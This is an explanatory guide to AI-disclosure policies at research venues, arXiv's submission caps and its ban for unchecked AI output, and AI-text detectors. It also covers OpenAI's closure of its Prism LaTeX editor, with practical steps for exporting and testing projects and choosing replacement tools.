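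The call for papers for the right year and track is the best place to start. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for its 2026 meeting. For 2027, it allows authors to use AI to create content if they disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

Rules can also differ within one conference. In 2026, NeurIPS warned authors submitting position papers, which argue for a point of view, that the AI policy for that track differed from the main programme's. It required them to state how they had used AI and to confirm that they had kept to the track's limits.

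Following the publisher's rule may not be enough either, because a conference can require more disclosure. ACM, a large publisher of computer science research, no longer asks authors to disclose AI help with writing, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026). It still requires disclosure when AI contributes to the research, for example to the code, analysis or figures. But two ACM conferences, FAccT and STOC (a leading conference in theoretical computer science), ask authors to disclose substantive AI use in preparing the paper.

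The journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and relaxed the ban that November. The table compares the relaxed rule with four newer ones. Authors should check the journal's website for later changes.

| Venue | What authors may do | What they must declare | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | Use AI in research and writing, but not for images without permission | Any use, with the tool, its version and the full prompts | Editors may stop considering the paper |
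| ACM | Use AI in research and writing | Use in the research, but not in the writing | All named authors are accountable |
| arXiv | Use AI as a tool | Significant use | Rejection, or a one-year ban for unchecked AI output |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Use AI within the track's limits | How they used it, if at all | Possible rejection without review |
| STOC 2027 | Use AI in research and writing | Substantive use, but not grammar corrections | Authors are fully responsible |

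None of these venues lets an author pass responsibility for a mistake to the model. ITCS, another theory conference, also accepts only humans as authors.

### Deciding what to declare and keeping a record

The hardest part is deciding what counts as substantive use. STOC's call for papers exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to the grammar or clarity of the authors' own text. Jacobs and colleagues count using AI to generate ideas as substantive, even though an idea from a chat may leave no AI-written sentence in the paper.

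A sensible rule is that authors should declare anything the model supplied that they didn't already have, such as a claim, a citation, a step in a proof or a new paragraph. In doubtful cases, an extra sentence of disclosure takes little effort and is much easier to write before anyone has complained.

Kretschmer (2026) opens *On AI Disclosures* with a good example of a disclosure. He names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists its tasks, including finding examples of computer use in mathematics, searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. He also says that he wrote all the text himself. This is more useful than "We used AI tools" because readers who know a model helped with the bibliography know to check it.

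Few authors can remember months later which paragraphs a model drafted, so they should keep a log while they write. For each substantive request, it can record the date, the tool, the prompt, what the authors kept and who checked it. Prism users who don't know which model they used can give the product and the dates instead. The log then makes it easy to write a statement such as this invented one:

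```latex
\section*{AI methodology}
We used OpenAI's Prism from March to May 2026. It suggested
11 of our 43 references and drafted Section 2. M. K. read all
11 works and revised the section. We did not use AI in the proofs.
```

Before submitting, authors should check every reference against its source and every figure against the data. They should also search the LaTeX source for remarks left by the model, including comments after percent signs. These comments don't appear in the PDF, but arXiv normally lets readers download the source.

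Every co-author should then approve the final version. arXiv typically holds them all responsible for a paper they agreed to submit, so one person's unchecked paragraph can get the others into trouble. After submission, the authors should keep the log and the exact files they sent, in case an editor asks how they produced a result.

### STOC 2027's experiment

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its 99-member programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number.

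In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone wanted a solution. Such a paper can contain a correct and valuable theorem, so the committee is worried about more than bad papers.

It had three practical concerns. If there were too many papers, the members couldn't discuss them properly. Authors from outside the field might submit mediocre work because they didn't know how high STOC's standards were. And authors who didn't understand their own accepted paper couldn't answer basic questions about it at the conference, where researchers go to learn from each other.

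After long debates, the committee voted for five changes:

- **At most five papers per author.** This was meant to keep the number of submissions low enough for proper discussion.
- **Named authors.** The committee wanted authors to stand behind their work. Names also make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.
- **Public submissions.** Authors are less likely to send an unfinished draft if everyone can read it. Reviewers can also give a public paper to a model without breaking confidentiality.
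- **A video by an author.** It should show that at least one author understands the result and can present it.
- **AI for everyone.** Authors and reviewers may use models but should disclose how. The committee suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph even in papers written without AI.

Making submissions public removes an obstacle to using AI in peer review. NeurIPS kept its position papers confidential, so it made reviewers promise not to write their reviews with AI. At STOC, a reviewer can ask a model to check a proof if the authors consent, and the review must describe how the reviewer used AI. Reviewers remain responsible for the judgement.

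However, public submission also lets everyone see which papers STOC rejected. When submissions carry names, a reviewer may trust a famous author more than an unknown one, a danger that Kusumegi and colleagues also warned about.

The video requirement is the most original of the five rules. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. At least one listed author has to be visible. AI may help with the slides and editing, but an author has to give the talk. STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its video doesn't arrive by the deadline, which was November 16.

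At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would last about 694 hours. If committee members split the videos evenly, each would watch seven hours, which seems reasonable to check whether the authors understand their work. But reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and they will probably skip many.

The instructions also let a reviewer reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, even though the video is only supplementary material. This could hurt nervous speakers and people who present in a second language, including some who benefit most from AI help with their prose. STOC doesn't judge production quality, but reviewers may find it hard to tell a bad explanation from a bad performance.

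Someone could also rehearse a script written by a model. A short live interview would be a better test than a recording because the interviewer could ask unexpected questions, but it would be much harder to organise for 1,665 papers.

It is too early to know whether the experiment works, because STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027. Without the rules, there might have been even more submissions, so the count alone doesn't show that the rules failed. Reviewers could test whether the videos help by scoring a sample of papers before and after watching them. If the scores hardly changed, the videos would be mostly a burden.

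ITCS follows a policy similar to the 2026 rules of STOC and of FOCS, another leading theory conference. FOCS is still deciding how to change its reviewing and format in 2027, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are asking researchers for their views until January 4 in *FOCS community survey*.

Conferences can also offer AI checks before deciding on papers. The organisers of STOC 2026 offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini that looked for technical mistakes before the submission deadline (*Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*). AISTATS 2027, a statistics and machine-learning conference, includes an AI review that authors receive with the human ones (*Call for Papers*).

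### Disclosure depends on honesty

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and he thinks academics should treat it as part of the research process. Disclosure helps readers decide what to check, and an honest author with a good log can write it in a few minutes.

In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a mailing-list discussion among programming-language researchers, one contributor asked whether reviewers would trust his claims less if he disclosed using AI. He argued against requiring authors to acknowledge AI use, partly because AI can help them produce machine-checked proofs, which may deserve more trust than ordinary ones.

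He has a good point about the proofs, because it matters little who wrote a proof if a computer has checked every step. But the computer doesn't check whether the introduction describes earlier work fairly, so disclosure is still useful for the rest of the paper.

Authors who disclose AI use risk a harsher review, which dishonest authors can avoid by saying nothing. A conference could reduce this unfairness by showing reviewers the AI statement only after they submit their first scores, though this wouldn't catch authors who lied.

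### What AI-text detectors can and can't prove

Early detectors of AI-written text were often wrong. In OpenAI's tests, its detector identified only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023. That year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

Newer detectors are much better. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago tested several on writing such as news articles and product reviews. Pangram did best, with error rates close to zero on longer passages. But scientific prose is more formulaic, and the tests predate the models of late 2026, so they don't establish a current error rate for papers.

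*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* reports that the detector Pangram flagged 2.7% of non-review computer science papers on arXiv from 2023. Even if every flag was wrong, Pangram's false-alarm rate on these papers was only about 3%. The real rate was probably much lower, since some authors were already using ChatGPT. These figures don't show how much AI text Pangram missed.

Even a small error rate matters when a detector screens a whole preprint server. If the detector falsely flagged 1% of human-written papers, it would produce 400 false accusations in a month with 40,000 such submissions. An author can't easily disprove such an accusation, although drafts and a version history may help.

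Most venues in the table allow AI-written text, so even a correct detector result can at best show that someone failed to disclose it. Detectors also can't check whether the experiment happened or the theorem is true.

Judging a paper by its type is also imprecise. In computer science, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* estimates that AI-generated non-review papers outnumber AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. arXiv's ban on unpublished reviews could remove half of the papers in the Computers and Society category, including many that people wrote themselves.

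The engineering preprint server engrXiv looks for problems in the content instead. Its warning signs include implausible assumptions, untestable claims, and long discussions of methods and data without any research output. Submissions with these signs may be delayed for closer examination. Checking for these faults takes more work than running a detector, but they make a paper bad whether a person or an AI wrote it.

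### Caps on submissions

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two new papers per calendar month across all subjects. 闻乐 (2026) reported that rejected papers also count toward this limit, because moderators have already spent time on them. An older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies.

Before October, moderators decided for themselves when to limit someone. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks.

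This can be true even though Contaldi found that most of the growth in mathematics came from new authors, very few of whom had more than five papers in a month. Contaldi counted people with papers on arXiv, while moderators also see the submissions they reject, so a few people could cause a lot of work without adding much to the published total.

Submissions to arXiv kept growing in the first month of the cap. According to Times Higher Education, arXiv received 42,152 in October, up from 40,363 in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too little to tell.

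STOC may have added to October's total. It told authors in its call for papers to submit their work to arXiv before the November 2 deadline, so some probably posted earlier than they would have otherwise.

The two sets of rules can also conflict. STOC allows five papers per author, but someone who started submitting to arXiv on October 1 could submit only two that month and two more on November 1 or 2. To enter five papers in STOC, the author would have needed an exception or a co-author to submit the fifth to arXiv.

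Co-authors can also get around the cap by taking turns submitting, since it applies only to the person who submits, as telescoper pointed out. This helps honest collaborations, but also groups that produce weak papers in bulk. The cap is hardest on productive researchers who work alone. According to Boboris, arXiv introduced the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The cap makes more sense as a temporary measure than as a judgement about how many good papers one person can write.

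A submission fee would also discourage bulk submission, but a well-funded lab could pay for 20 weak papers more easily than a student without a grant could pay for one good one.

### arXiv's ban for unchecked AI output

On May 14, 2026, Dietterich announced that authors who submitted unchecked AI output to arXiv would face a one-year ban, according to Economist Writing Every Day. Tay noted that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

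The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what the model wrote. 404 Media quoted Dietterich's examples, which include fabricated references, a model's offer to make further changes, and a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That goes a little too far, because a correct proof stays correct even if a reference is fake, but readers would have good reason to check everything else.

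One offence is enough for the ban. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm the evidence and authors can appeal, so the ban is not supposed to follow automatically from a detector's result.

Dietterich originally said that after the one-year ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. It sounded as though this requirement might be permanent. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder system to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases they first have to submit peer-reviewed work, but arXiv typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

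Sigurðsson also said that co-authors share responsibility only if they agreed to the paper, so someone whose name a stranger added shouldn't be punished. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without permission, he said, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration, though it may also suspend that person.

A one-year ban from arXiv would be serious for a physicist or mathematician, so authors have a strong reason to check their references. But the ban may catch too few people to change behaviour. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban. Readers can report papers after publication, which should raise the risk of being caught. But Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts who welcomed the policy doubted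 that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, but Sigurðsson said such tools have a short useful life because models improve and users adapt. The ban will mostly catch careless people. Someone who checks that every reference exists can still submit a paper about an invented experiment.

A fabricated reference is easier to prove than AI-written prose, because there is little to dispute if no journal, library or database has the work and its supposed authors say they didn't write it. An honest mistake in a real reference, such as a wrong year, probably wouldn't meet arXiv's standard of evidence. An author who finds a fake reference after posting should correct it at once and tell arXiv what happened.

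### Three authors

Suppose three researchers have real results and are ready to submit their papers. The first used Prism only to correct her grammar. The second used it to find sources and write his related-work section. The third gave it her results and had it write the entire paper.

| Venue | Grammar only | Related-work section | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | Declare | Declare, with prompts | Declare, with prompts |
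| ACM | No statement | No statement about the writing | No statement about the writing |
| arXiv | Probably no statement | Declare | Declare |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Declare | Check the limits, then declare | Probably not allowed |
| STOC 2027 | No statement required | Declare | Declare |

The first author has the least to declare, but she should still compare the edited paper with her draft. If a grammar correction changes a claim, she is responsible for the new claim even where she doesn't have to mention the model.

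The second author runs the greatest risk of a ban, because his section consists mostly of citations. He should read every source the model suggested and rewrite any sentence its source doesn't support. At STOC, he should also be ready to explain in the video how his result differs from earlier work, which will be difficult if he knows that work only from the model's summary.

ACM doesn't require the third author to disclose that she used AI for the writing, but she does have to declare any use of AI to analyse her data or make her figures. I think she should disclose the writing anyway, since readers would reasonably assume that she chose the words herself.

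She also has the most checking to do. She needs to compare every number with her results, confirm that the methods section describes what she did, and remove any explanation she can't defend. She could also present the paper to a colleague without notes. If she can't say why she left out four of the samples, she should go back to the data before submitting.

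## Why OpenAI closed Prism and how to get projects out

An author who submits a paper from Prism in December will probably get the referees' comments after Prism has closed. To revise the paper, she'll need a copy that compiles somewhere else.

OpenAI announced its OpenAI for Science group in September 2025 and launched Prism the following January. On April 17, 2026, 80 days after the launch, the group's founder, Kevin Weil, said he was leaving the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

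OpenAI split up Weil's group at the same time. Quartz (2026) reported that a spokesperson described this as moving the group's work into the teams that develop models, products and infrastructure. WIRED reported that the roughly ten-person Prism team would move under Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex. It also reported that OpenAI was winding down the Prism web app and planned to bring its features into the Codex desktop app.

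### When users found out

Some of the April coverage didn't make clear that Prism would close. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported only that Prism would become part of the Codex team. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* described a plan to bundle apps such as Prism into a single "super app". A Prism user who read either article could reasonably have expected the same editor to continue under a different team.

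OpenAI's own pages did little to correct this impression:

| Date in 2026 | What users could read |
|---|---|
| April 17 | Press reports that Prism would move to Codex, with WIRED reporting the end of the web app |
| About May 21 | OpenAI's help page, promising Git support and access for companies and universities |
| July 11 | OpenAI's product page, still promoting Prism |
| October 30 | A notice on OpenAI's launch post that Prism would shut down on January 1, 2027 |
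| November 4 | A report by 窓の杜 that OpenAI would then delete the data |

On May 22, a Linux user wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that they had "found out" about the plan to end Prism (*Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, 2026). The user didn't say how, but the press had been reporting the plan for five weeks. The help page, which OpenAI had updated around May 21, didn't mention a closure.

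In July, OpenAI still described Prism on its product page as a free LaTeX editor with ChatGPT and Codex built in. The dated notice probably went up between late August and October 30, because an August 24 copy of the launch post doesn't include it. This evidence is weak, since stored copies can lose banners. OpenAI may also have told users earlier by email or inside Prism.

If October 30 was close to the first notice, users had about nine weeks to leave, which is enough time to move a paper. OpenAI's conduct in the preceding six months is harder to defend, because it had already decided to move Prism's features elsewhere but still encouraged people on its help page to import their Overleaf projects. A student who started a thesis in Prism in June, expecting Git support soon, would not have learned from that page that she would have to move it before the end of the year.

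The outdated promises may have been an oversight, since the team had just changed managers and perhaps nobody was responsible for correcting the help page. But someone updated the page in May, and adding one sentence about the planned closure would have been enough to correct it.

### Why OpenAI closed it

In April, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the move and said it was part of an effort to unify the company's business and product strategy, according to WIRED. WIRED also reported that Fidji Simo, who oversaw product and business at OpenAI, had told staff the previous month that the company needed to simplify what it offered.

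This explains why Prism's team moved, but not fully why the web app closed, since the Codex team could have kept it running as a separate website. OpenAI evidently decided that wasn't worth the effort, and there are several possible reasons.

One possible reason is money. Quartz described OpenAI as shutting down side projects ahead of a possible stock-market listing, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI hit by further round of management departures* (2026) linked the end of the Sora video app to cost-cutting before a listing. This is the press's interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and it fits Sora better than Prism. Sora reportedly used about $1 million of computing a day. If each of Prism's ten people cost OpenAI $1 million a year, which is only an assumption, the team would have cost as much in a year as Sora's computing did in ten days. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what Prism's servers and free model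 access cost, but the savings from closing it were probably small for a company with $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025.

Prism did take up staff time, however. According to its help page, support staff had to unlink stuck Zotero accounts, investigate ZIP files that wouldn't import and recover missing projects. Users were still asking for Git, group libraries, private modes and storage in the EU. A ten-person team could easily spend most of its time on such requests without improving OpenAI's coding products.

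According to The Decoder, OpenAI was prioritizing coding and business customers to regain ground from Anthropic. Prism served neither group well, since it was free and excluded past members of company workspaces. OpenAI had planned to offer more powerful AI features in Prism through paid ChatGPT plans, but it could earn money from Codex through the same subscriptions and in a much larger market.

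Codex had also begun to handle some of the work in Prism. Neowin reported that since the March update, Prism users could have Codex analyse data and generate figures, so OpenAI was maintaining two interfaces to much of the same technology. Weil had said "Maybe" in January when asked whether Prism and Codex would become one app, so the idea of a merger predated the cuts. The March update may have been a first step towards a merger, or the team may have been improving a product it expected to keep.

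Low use may also have been a reason, but there is no good evidence for or against it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people used Prism, how many projects they created or how many papers they finished. The help page mentions a usage spike that overwhelmed the storage provider, so demand was once higher than the team had prepared for, but the spike doesn't show how many people kept using Prism.

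The missing figures don't necessarily mean that Prism failed. Companies like to announce good numbers, and OpenAI did publish figures for scientists' use of ChatGPT, which it repeated in July without mentioning Prism. But it could have had other reasons for not advertising a product it had already decided to close. OpenAI might have closed Prism even if it had been popular, since it also dropped Sora, which had briefly reached the top of Apple's App Store charts.

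OpenAI probably closed Prism because it wanted a single main app, and a free LaTeX editor was too small a product to be an exception. Weil's departure probably hurt Prism too, because he was the one who had sought out Crixet. Bill Peebles, who led Sora and left on the same day, argued that research like his needed protection from a company's main product priorities. The same may be true of a specialised tool for physicists and mathematicians, because a company is likely to staff a coding agent for businesses first.

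Prism was one of several separate apps that OpenAI discontinued in 2026. The company also closed the Sora app on April 26, according to its article *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and shut down its Atlas browser after ten months, as Hale reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).

In mid-November, two weeks after the closure notice was in place, OpenAI started a science blog and expanded its free ChatGPT programme for academics. These moves suggest that OpenAI still wanted to serve scientists but had decided to do so through its main products.

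### Exporting a project and testing the copy

It is safest for authors to save their work before Prism's shutdown date. OpenAI told Sora users that they could still export their data after that app closed, but Prism users can't count on the same.

It's better to export projects before the last week of December. Exporting requires a working connection to Prism's servers, and many people may try it at once that week. If a project is missing from the list, the author may also need help from support staff, who could be slow to answer over the holidays.

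1. **List the projects.** Go through the All Projects view and write down every paper worth keeping, including those that belong to co-authors. If one is missing, refresh the page. If it doesn't come back, contact support at once.

2. **Agree on a time to stop editing.** Otherwise a co-author may add a paragraph a minute after the export, and the saved copy won't contain it.

3. **Save a reference PDF.** Reload the project to force a clean build, then compile it and save the PDF under a name such as `prism.pdf`. Without it, there will be nothing to compare the new version with after January 1.

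4. **Export the project.** Click its name, then choose Export. The download may take a few seconds to start. Repeat this for every project on the list, since OpenAI's instructions cover one at a time.

5. **Unpack the ZIP.** Keep the original ZIP unchanged and work on the unpacked copy. Check that it contains all the `.tex` files, the images and the BibTeX file. Authors who added references through Zotero should look especially carefully for the BibTeX file, because the link to Zotero won't work outside Prism.

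6. **Compile the copy elsewhere.** Import it into another LaTeX editor, or compile it on a computer with LaTeX installed. For a paper whose main file is `main.tex` and which uses BibTeX, these commands run the necessary passes:

```bash
pdflatex main
bibtex main
pdflatex main
pdflatex main
```

A paper written for LuaLaTeX needs `lualatex` in place of `pdflatex`.

7. **Compare the two PDFs.** Check the number of pages, figures, tables and references, and search for "??" and "[?]". Then look at every figure.

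For a long paper, a program can compare the text. The free tool `pdftotext` extracts it from each PDF, and `diff` lists the lines that differ:

```bash
pdftotext prism.pdf old.txt
pdftotext main.pdf new.txt
diff old.txt new.txt
```

Some differences will be harmless. A different version of a LaTeX package may move line breaks, and a title page that prints today's date will change from one day to the next. A missing sentence or a different number in a table needs investigating. The comparison doesn't cover the content of most images, so the figures still need to be checked by eye.

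### Image paths that worked in Prism

Image paths that an author changed to suit Prism may fail after the export. Suppose a thesis has its chapters in a subfolder and an image called `plot.pdf` in the main folder. An author who followed OpenAI's advice on paths would have this line in `chapters/results.tex`:

```latex
\includegraphics{../plot.pdf}
```

If the main document loads the chapter with `\input`, an ordinary LaTeX installation follows the image path from the main folder. The path goes up one folder, which is outside the project, so LaTeX reports that the image is missing.

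The author can delete `../` from each path. If there are dozens of them, it's quicker to add one line near the top of the main document, after the command that loads the `graphicx` package:

```latex
\graphicspath{{chapters/}}
```

LaTeX then also tries `chapters/../plot.pdf`, which goes into the subfolder and back out, and finds the image. A project that already has a `\graphicspath` line needs `{chapters/}` added inside that line's outer braces, because a second command would replace the first.

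If the copy still doesn't compile, the author should find the first error in the log before Prism closes. She can then compare that passage with the original in Prism and check whether she forgot to export a file.

### Saving comments, old versions and prompts

The ZIP doesn't include comments. It's easiest to deal with them before exporting, by making the requested changes and discarding comments that no longer matter. Someone has to copy the rest by hand, along with each comment's author, date and the sentence it refers to. A line number alone isn't enough, because it becomes wrong when someone adds a line above it.

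A short list of comments can go in a text file next to the paper. Another option is to put each one in the LaTeX source, directly above the passage:

```latex
% [M. K., 3 Dec] Did we measure this before or after the repair?
The efficiency of the detector was 0.91 in run A.
```

Authors should remove such lines before posting the source on arXiv, particularly if a co-author has been frank about a competitor's paper.

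A screenshot of the comments is a useful backup because it shows which reply belongs to which comment. Screenshots are harder to search than text, so they work best alongside a text copy.

Prism also has a version history. OpenAI describes the ZIP as a compressed copy of the project and doesn't mention older versions, so it's safest to assume it leaves them out. Most authors need only a few, such as the version they sent to a journal and the last one before a major rewrite. If a paper is on arXiv, its submitted source is already there.

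An author who wants to keep an old version should first export the current one, then restore the old version, export it under a different name and return to the latest. In a shared project, restoring may change the paper for everyone, so co-authors shouldn't be editing at the time. If Prism displays the old text without restoring it, copying that text into a file is safer.

Old versions are also useful if someone later claims that a model wrote the whole paper. A few exported versions won't be as convincing as a complete history, but they're much better than the final text alone.

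Authors may also need the prompts they typed to the model. *Science* asks authors to declare the full prompts they used, and OpenAI doesn't state that the ZIP contains them. An author who hasn't kept a log should copy the substantive prompts now and note which parts of the paper they affected.

### Shared projects

OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what happens to shared projects at the shutdown. Since the company will delete Prism's data, all co-authors will probably lose access at the same time, whoever created the project.

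The group should name one person to export the project, test the copy and send it to everyone, because collaborators often assume that somebody else has saved the paper. A second person should open the ZIP to check that it is complete.

People should also look for old projects that others shared with them. A former student may have created the project for a paper and may no longer check the email address that OpenAI would write to. Any co-author who can still open the project should export it. Someone with a view-only link should ask a co-author with edit access for the ZIP, since OpenAI doesn't say whether viewers can export.

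View-only links will presumably stop working too. Anyone who shared one in a job application, grant report or email should send a PDF or a new link before January.

### Moving a project to Codex

OpenAI also offers a guide for moving from Prism to Codex, according to 窓の杜's headline about the closure. Authors can consult the guide for the current app's menus and settings. The basic move is simple because coding agents work on ordinary folders of files, like the unpacked ZIP.

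Before giving Codex access, it's wise to record the exported state in Git. On a computer with Git installed, someone in the project folder can type:

```bash
git init
git add .
git commit -m "Export from Prism"
```

The first command sets up the version record, the second selects all the files, and the third saves them. Afterwards, `git diff` shows every change to those files since the export. Prism users had been waiting for this sort of record, which makes the agent's edits much easier to check.

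The author can then open the folder in Codex. A cautious first request would be: "Compile main.tex and list the errors. Do not change any files." If LaTeX isn't installed, the author has to install it or use an environment that includes it, because Prism's server will no longer compile the paper. After any repairs, she should compare the new PDF with the reference PDF from Prism.

Codex can read the whole paper, edit several files and run LaTeX, so it covers most of what the model did in Prism, but it doesn't automatically provide the editor's features. The Linux user's forum post, *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, has a list of missing features, written by ChatGPT, that includes a live PDF preview, navigation from an error to the faulty line, a shared workspace, and editing that takes equations and references into account. The last of these is less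 convincing, because a capable model can work on equations in a terminal too. The missing preview is a fairer complaint, since an author adjusting a diagram wants to see the page after every change.

The complaint was about the command-line version of Codex. The user had heard that LaTeX rendering would come to the Codex app, but the app wasn't available on Linux in May. By July, OpenAI was showing LaTeX and Zotero among the tools that ChatGPT and Codex could connect to, so at least some support for papers had arrived. An author who needs a preview can keep the PDF open in a viewer that reloads it after each compile.

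Live co-editing is harder to replace. With Codex, each co-author would normally have a separate copy of the folder and merge changes through Git. This works well for co-authors who write different sections and already know Git, but much less well for a supervisor who wants to fix a sentence from her browser. A group with someone like that would be better off importing the exported ZIP into a shared LaTeX editor, even if one member also uses Codex.

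## Choosing between Overleaf, a coding agent and a science workspace

An author with an exported Prism project has to decide where to continue writing it. The three main kinds of tool differ in where the paper is stored and what the AI can act on.

An online editor with an AI assistant, such as Overleaf or Prism, lets co-authors write together, and the assistant works mostly on the text and its LaTeX code. A coding agent, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, works on a project folder that can hold the data and analysis scripts as well as the paper, and the agent can run the scripts. A science workspace, such as Anthropic's Claude Science or OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench (both released in summer 2026), combines data, code, literature searches and writing in one app and records how it produced each result.

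These designs overlap. Prism could run code after OpenAI built Codex into it in March, and Rosalind Workbench opens inside Codex.

### The argument at Prism's launch

Supporters of Prism argued by analogy with programming. The podcast *Latent Space* called it a "Cursor for Scientists", after a popular code editor with AI built in. Kevin Weil argued on the podcast that much of what programmers had gained from AI came from having it in the tools they already used, and expected the same for scientists.

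Some critics of Prism in the Hacker News discussion of the launch also liked using AI for LaTeX, but preferred other tools. DominikPeters described Prism as a very basic alternative to Overleaf plus "a shallow ChatGPT wrapper". He thought it couldn't compete with editing files locally, sharing them through GitHub and getting help from Claude Code or Codex. Another user didn't see the point of Overleaf either, saying that anyone could install LaTeX and that Claude was good at fixing layouts.

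Overleaf users, like Victor Powell, objected that most researchers don't want to learn programmers' tools. One recalled that colleagues used to email each other files with names like "draft-new-FINAL-v4.tex", until nearly everyone in the field moved to Overleaf. In another copy of the thread, a user listed the top three reasons for using Overleaf as "collaborative editing, collaborative editing, collaborative editing".

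A folder with a coding agent is more powerful for someone who can use it, but one co-author who can't makes it awkward for the whole group. Weil's comparison with programming also supports Prism less than it seems to, because the agents his critics preferred were programming tools too. OpenAI added a coding agent to Prism five weeks later. The researcher Povilas Karvelis, whom InfoQ quoted at the launch, expected Prism to be relevant "for another few years" until agents and knowledge graphs took over.

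### What Overleaf offers now

In January, a Hacker News user noted that Overleaf charged separately for its AI features. On July 2, Overleaf (2026) announced that every plan would include some AI at no extra cost. The limits below come from Overleaf's *plans and pricing* page at the start of December.

| Plan | Price per year | Collaborators per project | AI uses per day | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
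| Free | $0 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Student | $98 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Standard | $199 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Pro | $399 | Unlimited | Unlimited within fair use | Yes |

Overleaf's collaborator limit doesn't include the project's owner, so a free project can have two authors. Paid plans also add tracked changes, a full version history (free projects keep only the last 24 hours), 24 times the basic compile-time limit, and connections to Git, GitHub and Zotero. Organisations can pay to run Overleaf on their own servers. Users can turn off Overleaf's AI in their account settings, an option some former Crixet users missed having in Prism.

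Overleaf's AI tools can explain a compile error, write the code for a table or rephrase a sentence. Its Citation Reviewer scans a paper for unsupported claims and suggests sources from Dimensions, a database of published research, so the suggested works should exist. If an author asks for references in the chat, a language model generates them without using the database, so they need the same checks as references from Prism.

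Overleaf didn't mention Prism when it announced in July that it had added AI to its free plan. It said it did so because 81.6% of users in its latest survey used AI for research or study, and 60% used it for LaTeX. The change came five months after Prism's launch and looks like a response to a free competitor, but Overleaf also had to compete with general chatbots. It didn't match Prism's most generous offer, unlimited collaborators for free.

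### Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced the app on June 30. Claude Science runs on a laptop, a lab server or a computing cluster, and it can search more than 60 scientific databases. It saves every figure with the code and software environment that produced it, a plain-language explanation and the full conversation. A second agent looks for incorrect citations, numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match their code.

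In Anthropic's most striking example, Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to build a system of agents that read thousands of papers, store their main findings and write long review articles. One such review used to take his team up to two years. He now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages long. However, Anthropic chose this example itself, and Lecoq's team was still working with experts to improve the agents that check the text. Someone also has to read these long reviews before anyone can rely on them.

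OpenAI released Rosalind Workbench on August 28, according to *No. 024* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* (Torres, 2026). It is still a research preview, and its main guided task is analysing DNA sequencing data. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind* page, a researcher adds the files, approves an analysis plan, follows the run and checks the quality measures before deciding what to ask next. OpenAI has also opened its life-science plugins to all Codex users, but only approved organisations can run them with its specialised GPT-Rosalind model.

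Both workspaces are mainly for biologists and chemists. Claude Science can preview LaTeX and draft a manuscript, but *The Claude Science product guide* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends it for analysis, figures and results, and suggests other Claude products for documents. A mathematician whose paper has no data would gain very little from either.

### One correction in three designs

Suppose three people are writing a paper about whether plants grow taller under red light than under blue. Their data file has 60 plants under blue light, with an average height of 20.0 cm, and 80 under red light, with an average of 22.5 cm. Then a co-author discovers that 20 of the red entries are duplicates. The duplicates average 27 cm, so removing them leaves 60 red plants with an average of 21.0 cm. The advantage of red light shrinks from 2.5 cm to 1.0 cm.

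The figure and the table are now wrong, and so are three sentences in different parts of the paper:

1. "We measured 140 plants."
2. "Plants under red light were 2.5 cm taller on average."
3. "Red light produced markedly taller plants."

The first number becomes 120 and the second 1.0. The third sentence has no number to replace. The authors need a new statistical test and their own judgement to decide whether "markedly" can stay.

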